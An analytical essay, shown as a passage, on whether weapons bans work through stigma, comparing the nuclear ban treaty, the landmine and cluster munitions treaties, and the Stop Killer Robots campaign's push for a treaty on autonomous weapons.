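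The nuclear-armed states and the allies under American protection stayed away, with the possible exception of Australia. Democracy Now! counts it among the absentees, but a headline in Kawasaki's newsletter three days before the opening reported that the deputy speaker of Australia's lower house would attend as an observer. Even if Australia did send an observer, that would be a much smaller defection than supporters need.

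### Three assumptions that Williams doubts

Williams's study is the most detailed recent criticism of the strategy behind the treaty. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear warheads, published it, though with a disclaimer that the views are the author's own. Williams directs a nuclear policy programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. Because supporters of the treaty had written most of its history, she interviewed officials from the Obama and Trump administrations and drew on her own attendance at three of the humanitarian conferences.

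This design is good for finding out how American officials remember the negotiations. They told Williams that there had been no coordinated boycott, that they had been open to engagement at various points, and that they had not wanted NATO allies to take part because this could weaken the alliance's nuclear deterrence. They also said the subject never received senior-level attention under Obama, Trump or Biden. But an official who worked against the treaty has good reason to describe it as unimportant, and we cannot learn what the Russian or Chinese governments thought from American officials' memories.

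The interviews do contain some evidence that holders care. Washington worried about the treaty's effect on its allies, and Müller and Wunderlich report that opponents pressured governments that were considering signing. (Williams quotes their phrase "frantic intimidation campaign" as a description of supporters' methods, but in the original it refers to the opponents.) The opponents would not have done this if they had expected the treaty to have no effect. Still, fear of losing allies' cooperation is a practical worry, which a government can have without feeling disgraced.

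Williams finds that the treaty's supporters have carried out their plan fairly well, but that it has not produced disarmament. She thinks the plan depends on three doubtful assumptions.

Past nuclear cuts followed improvements in relations between the great powers, and several European states recently left the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. Both facts cast doubt on the assumption that law drives disarmament. Supporters hope that the ban will become part of customary international law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty. A rule becomes customary law only if nearly all states follow it because they believe the law requires it. Müller and Wunderlich consider this unattainable, since the objecting states make up over 20 percent of UN members and have more than half of the world's population. More time would not help as long as these states go on objecting.

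The treaty can be hard to apply even to its members. In 2023 Russia tested a nuclear-capable missile at a range in Kazakhstan, a treaty member that must not assist anyone with nuclear weapons. The Kazakh government said it had complied because the test involved no nuclear weapon or explosive device.

Another assumption is that outsiders can influence the states that have nuclear weapons. Williams accepts that campaigners and non-nuclear states can change how people talk about nuclear weapons, but doubts that this influences the governments that rely on those weapons for security. The Swedish, Swiss and Norwegian decisions support her doubt.

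The last assumption is that if one nuclear-armed state joined the treaty, others would follow. Williams fears that democracies would disarm while authoritarian states kept their weapons, because campaigners can put more pressure on democracies. This objection also bears on the first state's decision, because a government will value its arsenal more if it expects to disarm alone than if it expects its rivals to disarm too. South Africa's decision to dismantle its bombs did not lead any of today's nine nuclear-armed states to do the same.

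### What the supporters reply

Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat who helped bring about the treaty and later wrote a history of it, has answered many of these points, and Williams quotes him at length. Kmentt calls a ban "no panacea" but one of many necessary steps, and says it creates a legal basis for eliminating the weapons once the states that have them are ready. He cites the conventions on biological and chemical weapons as precedents.

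This is a sensible reason to have the treaty, but it undercuts much of the argument from stigma. If the treaty becomes useful once nuclear-armed states are ready to disarm, something else has to make them ready. The precedents are also weaker than they look, because the leading military powers helped negotiate both conventions and joined them.

Kmentt's criticism of the alternative is stronger. Nuclear-armed states say they will disarm when the world is safer, but he answers that some real or perceived imbalance between states will always exist, which gives nuclear-armed states an excuse not to disarm "in perpetuity". Williams concedes much of this, writing that the step-by-step approach has reduced large arsenals but has no clear route from a small arsenal to none. She also agrees with Kmentt that states without nuclear weapons have their own security interests, since a nuclear war between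 others could devastate them. These points weaken the nuclear-armed states' position, but they do not make the ban more effective.

Another reply is that membership is the wrong measure of the treaty's effect. Kjølv Egeland, a researcher sympathetic to the treaty, argues that pressure on American allies could just as well make them more willing to engage nuclear-armed states in serious negotiations. Similarly, Müller and Wunderlich suggest that NATO, under public pressure, might refuse to join the ban but still withdraw the American bombs stored in Europe and rely on aircraft and submarines based elsewhere. They also describe the opposite reaction, in which governments warn of nuclear blackmail, stigmatise the campaign in return and strengthen deterrence. Events since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 look much more like this second outcome.

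Müller and Wunderlich, writing in 2020 before the treaty entered into force, judged that the effect of its moral pressure was uncertain and likely to be weakest in Russia and China. They were equally unconvinced that the ban harms disarmament, arguing that the treaty resulted from the long deadlock over disarmament and so cannot have caused it. The record of the NPT supports them, since its 2015, 2022 and 2026 review conferences all ended without agreement after disputes that were not about the ban. In 2015 the United States blocked a text over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia objected to language about a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the latest failure largely to a quarrel between the United States and Iran over wording about Iran's nuclear programme.

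### The missing comparison and the short record

Determining what the treaty has changed requires knowing what governments would have done without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nine nuclear-armed states now have 12,300 warheads and would have had 12,800 without the treaty. The treaty would then have prevented 500 warheads, even though the world total kept rising. But an observer would see the same 12,300 if the treaty had made no difference.

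Comparing countries does not show whether stigma has restrained democracies. The United States has been modernising its arsenal at a roughly constant size, while China and North Korea, where campaigners can do little, have been expanding theirs fastest. One would expect this pattern if stigma restrained democracies, but also if it had no effect, because New START limited American strategic weapons until February 2026 and China began with a far smaller arsenal.

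The record is also short, since the treaty has been in force for less than six years. In 2021 Alicia Sanders-Zakre and Beatrice Fihn of ICAN predicted only that nuclear-armed states would begin to engage with it and adjust their policies "within the next decade", so their prediction could not be called wrong until about 2031. Norms also need not spread at a steady rate. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky, whom Williams cites, describes international change as long periods of stability interrupted by sudden transformations, so nine years without a shift would not rule out a rapid one later. But a long wait weakens the argument from stigma, which requires the change to come before the harm.

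In its first nine years, the treaty has not been enough to make any nuclear-armed state disarm or join. That holds even if arsenals would have grown faster without it. The reasons it failed to win over Norway, Sweden and Switzerland are also fairly clear, because their governments stated them publicly. They shared the humanitarian concern and had no warheads to lose, but they put their security ties or their fear of a worsening world first. A state with its own arsenal has more to give up, so it is unlikely to yield to the same pressure under the same threats.

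The evidence does not show that stigma can never work. A major war in Europe has been under way for most of the time the treaty has been in force, and moral pressure might count for more in calmer times. However, Müller and Wunderlich observe that the superpowers made progress on disarmament whenever their relations improved, long before there was a ban. If arsenals shrink again during a future détente, it will be hard to tell how much the treaty contributed.

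## Landmines and cluster munitions: when states outside a ban obey part of it

The nuclear ban has a poor record so far, but its designers copied two earlier treaties that had done better. The Mine Ban Treaty, signed in Ottawa in 1997 and in force since 1999, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 does the same for bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. States negotiated both treaties outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

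If those powers changed their conduct anyway, stigma may be stronger than the nuclear record suggests.

### How a treaty can reach states that reject it

The political scientist Bower, in *Norms Without the Great Powers*, argues that the landmine ban changed the conduct of states outside it. He treats international law as a social practice, in which a treaty changes what governments expect of one another and those expectations put pressure on members and non-members alike. He calls landmines a hard case for this theory, and finds that behaviour changed widely among both members and non-members, including the United States. E-International Relations' *Review* of his later book adds that some states outside the treaty have partly adapted to it and support a complete ban at some future date. In Bower's view, these states have to engage with expectations they officially reject.

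A mine ban can restrain states that never join it. Members close their factories and destroy their stocks, which leaves the remaining producers with fewer customers and governments that want mines with fewer sellers. Members also promise not to help anyone do what the treaty forbids. This makes mines awkward for the United States, which never joined, because most of its allies did and their soldiers may not help lay them. A government in that position has a reason to restrict its own use of mines, particularly if it rarely uses them. It then has to explain any exception, and critics can hold it to that explanation the next time.

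Only part of this process depends on stigma. A factory without orders will close even if its owner feels no shame, and an American general may avoid mines just to keep joint operations simple. Stigma matters mainly at the end, when a government has to justify itself.

Bower acknowledges that his evidence has limits. According to E-International Relations, he warns that some non-members try to get around the ban by appealing to other legal rules that restrict when mines can be used but don't ban them. His other case, the International Criminal Court, gave less encouraging results.

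### Factories, stockpiles and trade

About 50 countries made antipersonnel mines before the treaty, and about 12 are now active or potential producers, according to figures that DW cites from the campaign group Handicap International. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a "virtual end" to transfers of these mines. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a campaigners' guide from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, says that 94 treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. A 2026 press release from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention puts the total at over 53 million.

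Most of these large changes took place among treaty members. The destroyed stockpiles belonged to states that had promised to destroy them, and most of the former producers also joined. Some had already stopped production for their own reasons. The Independent's *Poland ready to lay mines for 'East Shield' amid Russian threat* notes that Poland told the UN in 1995 that it had given up production in the mid-1980s, long before the treaty existed.

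The fall in trade is better evidence about outsiders, because several of the big producers never joined the treaty and could have kept selling. But the treaty was not the only cause, since the US Congress banned American exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992, when the campaign against them was just beginning.

Mine use is a more direct measure of compliance. The 2026 edition of the campaigners' annual report, the *Landmine Monitor*, found new use by four governments outside the treaty (Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran) and by one member, Ukraine, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Some 35 states are now outside the treaty, so about thirty of them apparently laid no mines. This is weak evidence that they were obeying the ban, because many were not at war and could easily leave their mines in storage. Armed groups, which cannot join the treaty,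 laid new mines in a dozen countries.

Casualty figures are a poor guide to compliance, because they can rise after a war ends even if nobody lays new mines. DW reports that landmine victims fell from more than 20,000 a year to under 5,000. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) records that the total has since risen to at least 6,929 in 2025, including victims of other unexploded ordnance. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links that figure to new use, production and acquisition. New mines clearly caused many of the 1,891 casualties in Myanmar. But Syria's casualties rose by more than half, to 1,602, largely because civilians were returning to land that earlier fighting had contaminated.

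### American landmine policy from 1997 to 2026

The United States has repeatedly changed its landmine policy without joining the treaty. President Clinton declined to sign in 1997, mainly because of mines defending South Korea, but set a goal of joining by 2006 if the armed forces could find alternatives. President George W. Bush dropped that goal in 2004. His administration planned to give up "persistent" mines, which stay dangerous indefinitely, but keep those designed to destroy or deactivate themselves.

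President Obama brought US policy closest to the treaty. In June 2014, his administration announced that the United States would no longer produce, acquire or replace antipersonnel mines, according to the Stimson Center. That September the Pentagon said it would not use them outside the Korean Peninsula, and would not "assist, encourage or induce" others outside Korea to do what the treaty prohibits, according to *Hagel Supports Changes to U.S. Policy on Landmines* (2014). The United States had refused to sign the treaty but used its wording to limit its own armed forces, which is strong evidence for Bower's argument.

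Obama's limits on landmines lasted less than six years. In January 2020 the Trump administration allowed American commanders to use mines again, saying that the limits could put troops at "a severe disadvantage", as Good Morning America reported. The new policy permitted non-persistent mines "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", but when reporters asked what might count as exceptional, a Pentagon official offered no specific scenario, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy*. However, the military kept dismantling its old persistent mines.

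President Biden restored the limits in June 2022. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the United States would stop developing, producing and exporting antipersonnel mines and would destroy any it did not need for South Korea's defence. In November 2024 Biden approved sending mines to Ukraine, although the treaty forbade Ukraine to acquire them, as Common Dreams points out. The treaty's review conference took place in Cambodia that month, and mine survivors protested there, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

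On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed the policy again with a memo that rescinded Biden's rules and ordered officials to recommend new ones within 90 days. The new rules were still supposed to limit the risk to non-combatants. In the memo, Hegseth called mines a "force multiplier" and proposed lifting all geographic limits on their use, according to a Washington Post article in the Daily Herald. The Quaker lobby group FCNL says the United States now has no ban on using antipersonnel mines.

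Each administration felt it had to give reasons, as Bower would expect. But governments give reasons for most things they do, and the phrase "exceptional circumstances", with no example given, hardly restricts anyone. Democratic presidents tightened the rules and Republican ones loosened them, so the treaty seems to have worked mainly through officials who already sympathised with it, as we would expect from Adler-Nissen's account of shaming. Even Biden, who did sympathise, made an exception once an important partner needed mines.

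American use of landmines has been steadier than American policy on them. The only reported use since the 1991 Gulf War was a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002. The norm against mines may explain this, or American forces may have had little need for them because they have mostly fought far from home with control of the air.

### Cluster munitions

States outside the cluster munitions treaty show less sign of complying with it, though the treaty has had some commercial effect. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making the weapons, after orders had fallen and political resistance in Washington had made it hard to get foreign sales approved.

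In July 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions from its own stocks to Ukraine. Russia had been firing them there since its full-scale invasion began, and Ukraine had used them too. None of the three countries belongs to the treaty banning them, so none of them broke it. American officials stressed that few of the bomblets in the American shells would fail to explode, and that Ukraine had promised to record where it fired them. The Biden administration evidently felt a need to justify the transfer, but went ahead with it.

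Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, nearly 240 percent more than the year before, and 87 percent of the casualties were civilians, according to the latest *Cluster Munition Monitor* (cited in MAG, 2026).

### Who left, when and why

Both treaties have also lost members because of the war. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first state to do so. In the same month it joined Poland, Latvia and Estonia in deciding to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland followed. These were the first withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty. The three Baltic exits took effect in late December 2025 and Finland's in January 2026, according to Torre News' *Poland to produce landmines, abandoning treaty*. Poland's took effect on 20 February 2026. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined the Mine Ban Treaty, which now has 162 members.

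All five governments cited the threat from Russia as their reason. The Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* adds that the decision came after Washington hinted that it might put conditions on its promise to defend NATO allies. A country that doubts its allies will come to its defense has more use for landmines, which can slow an invasion.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but a state at war has to wait until the war ends. Ukraine announced in June 2025 that it would withdraw, and in July it declared the treaty suspended while the fighting lasted. The *Landmine Monitor* says the treaty allows no such suspension (UN News, 2025). It also cites signs that Ukraine laid new mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently from drones.

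Some of the states that left the treaty are now rearming. According to an article on ReliefWeb, Finland finished destroying a stockpile of one million mines in 2015, and Poland finished destroying a slightly larger one in 2016. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that both now plan to manufacture antipersonnel mines by the million. According to ThePrint, the Polish manufacturer Belma says it could export them to Ukraine and to NATO countries bordering Russia, some of which have already shown interest. Those sales would reopen a trade that the treaty had nearly ended. Latvia and Estonia have not announced plans to produce mines.

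The Harvard guide advises campaigners to present setbacks like these as the acts of particular states and not as the collapse of the norm. That is partly fair, since more than 160 countries are still members, but the five that left are a better test of the norm than those that stayed. They had been legally bound by the ban for years and almost certainly understood it. Mines then became more valuable to them, and they gave up the treaty within about three years of Russia's invasion. This could have happened even if the stigma had not weakened, because mines had become worth more to them than the standing they would lose by having them.

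Poland and Finland probably also lost little standing. The governments whose opinion matters most to them are their NATO allies, and the most powerful of these, the United States, had just sent mines to Ukraine.

### Which of these conditions autonomous weapons share

Non-members obeyed part of the landmine ban under favourable conditions, as most of them thought they could manage without mines. The ReliefWeb article still calls the military advantages of mines marginal, but The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) cites military analysts who think mines could help Ukraine slow Russian advances. A weapon's military value depends on the war a country expects to fight. Campaigners against autonomous weapons start from a worse position than campaigners against mines did in 1997, because the leading military powers are investing in autonomous weapons as a weapon of the future,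 while few generals thought of the antipersonnel mine that way.

Mines also had many visible victims. Mines go on killing and maiming for decades, often in places at peace, and Humanity & Inclusion's *Civilian Casualties Remain Alarmingly High as Use of Landmines Spreads* notes that many victims are people returning home long after the fighting. Survivors could travel to conferences and show diplomats their injuries. Autonomous weapons have no comparable group of survivors. The Harvard guide cites civilians killed by armed drones and by attacks planned with AI as a warning of what autonomous weapons might do. A government can answer that a person made the decision in those attacks and that the proposed ban would not have prevented them.

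Landmines and autonomous weapons are most alike in having substitutes. An army that gives up antipersonnel mines can still lay anti-tank mines. Arab News' *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* explains that the treaty allows these because a person's weight is not meant to set them off. Similarly, armies that give up autonomous weapons can still fly drones with a human pilot choosing each target. But a piloted drone needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, while a drone that chooses its own targets can carry on without one. Piloted drones therefore work least well against a capable opponent, which is when an army would most want autonomous ones.

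## What the Stop Killer Robots campaign took from the nuclear ban campaign

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots uses much the same methods as the campaign against landmines, although autonomous weapons lack several of the conditions that helped the landmine ban. It also resembles ICAN, but it took less from ICAN than the resemblance suggests, because both campaigns inherited most of their shared methods from the landmine campaign. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, four years before the nuclear ban treaty existed and only three years after ICAN had rebuilt its message around humanitarian harm. ICAN contributed some experienced staff, the example of taking a ban through the UN General Assembly, and probably the idea of a pledge for legislators.

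### How the campaign began

Academics were the first to call for limits on autonomous weapons. In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, proposed a global code of conduct, and in 2009 he and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) to promote regulation. According to *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019), Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross at first turned the subject down as "too science-fiction". In 2011 two veterans of the cluster munitions campaign set up a small group called Article 36, which in March 2012 became the first non-governmental organisation to call publicly for a ban. Human Rights Watch issued its own call that November and helped assemble a coalition, largely from organisations it had worked with before.

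The campaign launched in London in April 2013. Six of the eight organisations on its steering committee had worked closely on the landmine campaign, as had the leaders of a seventh, Article 36. The coalition now has more than 300 members, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen compared six disarmament campaigns to find out why such similar coalitions keep forming around such different weapons. They used links between organisations' websites, interviews and campaigners' career histories. They argue that campaigners build up contacts and expertise that would be hard to replace, so when one campaign winds down they look for a new subject that suits what they already know. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who had helped to coordinate the landmine campaign and then coordinated Stop Killer Robots, told them, "We don't do arms control," and called her organisation's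 work humanitarian disarmament.

This evidence shows that the same people ran several of the campaigns. It is weaker evidence of their motives, because people also repeat methods that have worked, and this one had already produced two treaties. At a 2018 meeting at Harvard, some campaigners themselves warned that humanitarian disarmament should not become a "wind-up" machine.

### What it borrowed, and from whom

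The humanitarian message came from the landmine campaign. At an early ICAN rally in 2007, supporters carried traditional slogans such as "Peace Not War". ICAN changed its message to focus on the humanitarian costs of nuclear weapons in 2010, as the cluster munitions campaign was winding down and its members were beginning to join ICAN. The campaign against autonomous weapons therefore got its message from the same people as ICAN, at about the same time.

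The Stop Killer Robots coalition has roots in the campaigns against landmines and nuclear weapons. Norwegian People's Aid, the Dutch peace organisation PAX and Article 36 took part in ICAN's reorganisation in 2012 and now help lead Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch links the coalition to the landmine campaign but not to ICAN, because it does not work on nuclear disarmament. Some of the staff came directly from the nuclear campaign. Clare Conboy, the head of campaigns, served on ICAN's steering group and helped run its media work during the treaty negotiations. Elizabeth Minor, the head of policy, lobbied at the same negotiations for the provisions on helping victims and cleaning up land.

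Stop Killer Robots works with a core group of willing governments, as did the nuclear ban campaign and the earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) lists Austria, Ireland and Mexico in the core groups that led all three of the earlier negotiations. The same three countries were among 23 states that called for new rules on autonomous weapons in March 2022. That October, Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who helped bring about the nuclear ban treaty, read a similar statement at the UN General Assembly on behalf of 70 states.

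The name "killer robots" has no equivalent in ICAN's campaign. Wareham credits it to Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the landmine campaign she coordinated. Campaigners against mines and nuclear weapons kept the weapons' ordinary names and made them repulsive by showing what the weapons did to people. Autonomous weapons had no such record of injuries, so campaigners had to rely on the new name alone to condemn them.

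Regional conferences were part of the landmine and cluster munitions negotiations, which moved between cities such as Johannesburg, Lima and Wellington. Stop Killer Robots' *Negotiating a Treaty on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) recommended regional meetings that would produce joint declarations, and several governments soon held them. The campaign's *The story so far* records that 33 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent treaty negotiations after a meeting in Costa Rica in February 2023. Caribbean governments adopted a declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September, and West African governments adopted one in Sierra Leone in April 2024. Later that month Austria hosted a conference in Vienna for 144 states, which looked more like the humanitarian conferences that preceded the nuclear ban.

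An important difference from the landmine process was that the recent regional declarations set no date for a treaty and did not make signing a condition of taking full part in negotiations. A government could take full part in the final landmine negotiations only if it had signed a declaration committing it to conclude a treaty by the end of 1997.

In 2022 the campaign launched a pledge for members of parliament. The campaign may have modeled it on ICAN's pledge for legislators, or on a declaration on autonomous weapons that Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, opened for signature in 2020.

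Stop Killer Robots also adopted the claim that a treaty can influence states that don't join it. It argued that a treaty would change norms "including within states that may resist joining a treaty at the outset", and pointed out that earlier weapons treaties, including the nuclear ban, gained many members after they entered into force. But this is evidence that states join treaties late, and the argument from stigma needs evidence that states change without joining. Human Rights Watch came closer to providing it when it reported that many of the 47 countries that had cluster munitions but had not joined the treaty banning them were phasing them out. The nuclear ban campaign and the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions all claimed to influence states outside their treaties, but the better evidence comes from landmines and cluster munitions.

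Stop Killer Robots drew most clearly on the nuclear ban campaign for its negotiating procedure. Human Rights Watch presented the landmine and cluster munitions treaties as models for negotiating outside the UN, and the nuclear ban as the model for negotiating within it, through the General Assembly.

### From a ban to bans and rules

In the campaign's early years, Human Rights Watch argued for a pre-emptive ban instead of regulation. It said that a complete prohibition would be clearer and easier to enforce, and that it "creates greater stigma". It also warned that under regulation, governments could acquire the weapons and would then be tempted to use them illegally.

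By the end of 2021, Stop Killer Robots had changed its demand. Its pamphlet for policy makers, *Stopping Killer Robots*, proposed a treaty with a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any that nobody can meaningfully control, for example because nobody can limit where and for how long they operate. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful, subject to rules that keep them under control. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, contains the same combination, and the campaign's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) still calls for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate".

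A warship gun that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an order is an autonomous weapon under the pamphlet's definition, because sensors determine the exact target and the moment of firing. It could still be lawful if the crew limited the area and time in which it could fire and understood what would set it off. A drone that searched a town for people carrying rifles would be illegal however accurate it was, because it would target people.

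This change moved the campaign away from ICAN's approach. The nuclear ban treaty bans all nuclear weapons, so no state can claim that its own are a permitted kind. Under the newer proposal, a government can keep autonomous weapons and make that claim. By Human Rights Watch's earlier reasoning, this should weaken the stigma.

But the stigma may now apply to something different. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in 2022 that a treaty would help by "stigmatizing the removal of human control", according to Radio Free's *Necessary and Urgent* (2022). This stigma would apply to a way of using force, much as the nuclear taboo applies more to using the bomb than to owning it. However, while witnesses can recognise a nuclear explosion, they may be unable to tell whether a person chose a drone's target.

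The mixed demand is easier for governments to support. Human Rights Watch reports that Italy liked the combination of bans and rules because it preserved human control without holding back technology. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* urges governments to get past a "ban or bust" mentality. That phrase describes the campaign's original demand much better than its present one.

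### Did the campaign copy the wrong model?

Two German political scientists, Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, argued that the campaign was following earlier successes too closely. This was friendly criticism, since Frank Sauer belongs to ICRAC, one of the campaign's leading members. (He is not the Sauer who wrote about nuclear stigma with Reveraert.)

Rosert and Sauer compared autonomous weapons with two weapons that states had banned, blinding lasers in 1995 and antipersonnel landmines in 1997. Diplomats and campaigners often cite both bans as precedents. States negotiated the first within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and the second outside it. Drawing on earlier research into how norms arise, Rosert and Sauer examined three groups of factors in each case: how campaigners present the issue, which actors they mobilise or put under pressure,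 and which institution they use.

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Blinding is cruel and easy to imagine | Mines maim civilians | The name suggests science fiction, and the weapons have no typical form or injury |
| Actors | The Red Cross persuaded governments through expert meetings | More than a thousand organisations, with survivors and celebrities | 160 organisations, with strong support from AI experts |
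| Institution | Sweden and France led the effort within the CCW | Canada led negotiations outside the CCW, with voting by two-thirds majority | Talks in the CCW under consensus, with 30 states for a ban and none leading |

The earlier bans on blinding lasers and landmines had both looked difficult at first. Some people found the lasers acceptable because blinding a soldier seemed better than killing him. The Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the medical, psychological, technical and legal aspects, and the United States went from opposing a ban to being one of its main supporters. Armies had long regarded mines as lawful and indispensable. Campaigners changed that view with casualty data from field hospitals, photographs of victims and studies showing that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars.

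Rosert and Sauer found that the campaign against autonomous weapons was doing well with people and organisations, but had weaknesses in the issue and the institution. Autonomy is a function that almost any weapon could have, which makes it hard to define clearly what should be stigmatised. The legal argument was also less secure than those against blinding lasers, which cause unnecessary suffering, and mines, which cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The laws of war already forbade both kinds of harm, but an autonomous weapon does not necessarily break either rule. If campaigners say that machines cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, better technology may prove them wrong.

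They thought it was too early to leave the CCW. Research on norms suggests that a new norm spreads quickly once about a third of all states support it, including some influential ones, and the campaign had far less support than that.

They recommended three changes. Campaigners should base their case on human dignity, which better software cannot restore. They should ask for a legal duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons. And they should stay in the CCW but press its members to decide by majority vote, which the convention does not rule out.

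The comparison reveals differences that campaigners had overlooked, but it cannot show that those differences explain the lack of a treaty. Both earlier campaigns succeeded, so there is no failed campaign to check the factors against. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that their study cannot rank the factors or show which combination is enough.

They also focus more on campaign strategy than on what armies want. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, compared the same campaign with the one against landmines and suggested that military value might be the most important difference. Autonomous weapons could, for example, help armies stop swarms of missiles. If their military value is the main obstacle, better arguments from campaigners will win over some hesitant governments but probably not the leading military powers.

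### What campaigners replied and what they changed

Campaigners' own publications answer part of this criticism. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* concedes that no single earlier agreement is a model for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but argues that drafters can find a precedent for each part in existing law or in voluntary principles on AI. This is a good answer to governments that call the technology too new for a treaty, but it does not show that a treaty assembled this way would stigmatise the weapons.

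Support has also grown. In 2022, 70 states, more than a third of the UN's 193 members, joined a statement that Kmentt read out. They agreed on the need for international rules and limits, which is less than the ban that 30 states had supported in 2020. The cluster munitions process offers some encouragement, because 46 states endorsed its goals in February 2007 and 107 adopted the treaty fifteen months later.

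The advice to stay in the CCW has not convinced campaigners. After another failed meeting, Richard Moyes, a co-founder of Article 36, wrote that the claim that the CCW was the only appropriate forum looked "increasingly desperate" (Moyes 2022, *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely*). A move to majority voting would also need the agreement of the states that benefit from consensus. In March 2022, Russia alone prevented formal talks by refusing to accept the agenda.

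The campaign's demands and arguments are now close to what Rosert and Sauer recommended. Its central demand is now human control, and it talks more about the indignity of reducing people to data. Rosert and Sauer cannot take much credit for the new demand because, as they noted, the campaign had already begun to ask for a duty of human control in a 2019 working paper.

Events have made the name Stop Killer Robots sound less like science fiction. In its *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (2025), the campaign told diplomats that autonomous weapons were no longer a future problem, citing reports from Gaza and Ukraine of weapons with "concerning levels of autonomy". This makes the issue more urgent, but it also weakens the laser precedent, because states may be losing the chance to act before armies depend on the weapon.

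### How campaigners are adapting in 2026

In May 2026 the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic published a campaigning guide based on interviews with 14 campaigners, including three from Stop Killer Robots and two from ICAN. Docherty, the lead author, belongs to the same movement as the interviewees, all of whom spoke of its value. The interviews are useful for learning what campaigners intend to do, but they don't test whether it works.

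Funding for humanitarian organisations fell by more than 30 percent between 2024 and 2025, and campaigners now find it harder to get visas for meetings in New York. Alma Taslidžan of Humanity & Inclusion said that her organisation could no longer do research, travel or bring survivors to conferences as it wanted to. The presence of survivors did the most to move diplomats in the landmine campaign, and these limits threaten campaigners' ability to use the same method.

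One response is to spend less effort on diplomats and more on the officials and voters in their home countries. Taslidžan wants campaigners to speak less in Geneva and more in Nairobi, Brussels and Washington. The clinic recommends leaving more of this work to national groups, because they understand local politics and governments find it harder to dismiss them as outsiders. It also suggests reaching people through businesses, as ICAN has done with an Italian bank that gives its customers information about nuclear disarmament. The interviewees were based in Europe, the Americas and the Middle East, and the guide contains little advice on how to influence Moscow or Beijing.

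The campaigns also plan to cooperate more closely. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, thinks working separately makes little sense in a fragmented world. The clinic proposes joint funding bids, shared staff and public support for one another after setbacks. When five states left the landmine treaty, the other major disarmament campaigns joined in condemning them. Closer cooperation should save money, but it will also make the campaigns still more alike, which was the worry at Harvard in 2018.

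The advice to appeal to national security is a bigger change. Campaigners can tell a government that a ban protects its soldiers and civilians by keeping a weapon out of its enemies' hands. This may work better on a frightened public than another account of civilian suffering. But the argument depends on the enemy obeying the ban too. It also gives each government a reason to reconsider the ban when the threat changes, whereas stigma is supposed to hold even when a weapon would be useful.

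The interviewees disagreed about how much governments still care about preventing human suffering. Isabelle Jones of Stop Killer Robots believes states know it is in their interest to be seen doing so, and that this gives campaigners something to build on. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said states were setting agreements aside to protect their borders "at any cost". Both can be right, because a government may want to look humane and still decide, as Poland and Finland did with landmines, that its defence matters more.

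## A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major military powers

The argument that a ban works through stigma depends on a large majority of states condemning the banned technology in law. Most governments say they want binding rules on autonomous weapons, yet twelve years after the first talks there is no treaty. They have been seeking one through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any of the 128 member states can block it.

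### How consensus becomes a veto

A UN legal opinion of 2005, which Human Rights Watch quotes in *An Agenda for Action*, defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". The consensus rule covers procedure as well as substance, so Russia could hold up the March 2022 meeting by itself. Its stated reason was that sanctions kept its representatives from travelling to Geneva. The meeting lost two of its five days to the dispute and spent the other three in informal sessions with no official standing.

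Consensus formally protects small countries as much as large ones. Human Rights Watch argues that in practice a great power can object without much hesitation, while a small state that blocks a decision risks alienating allies it needs.

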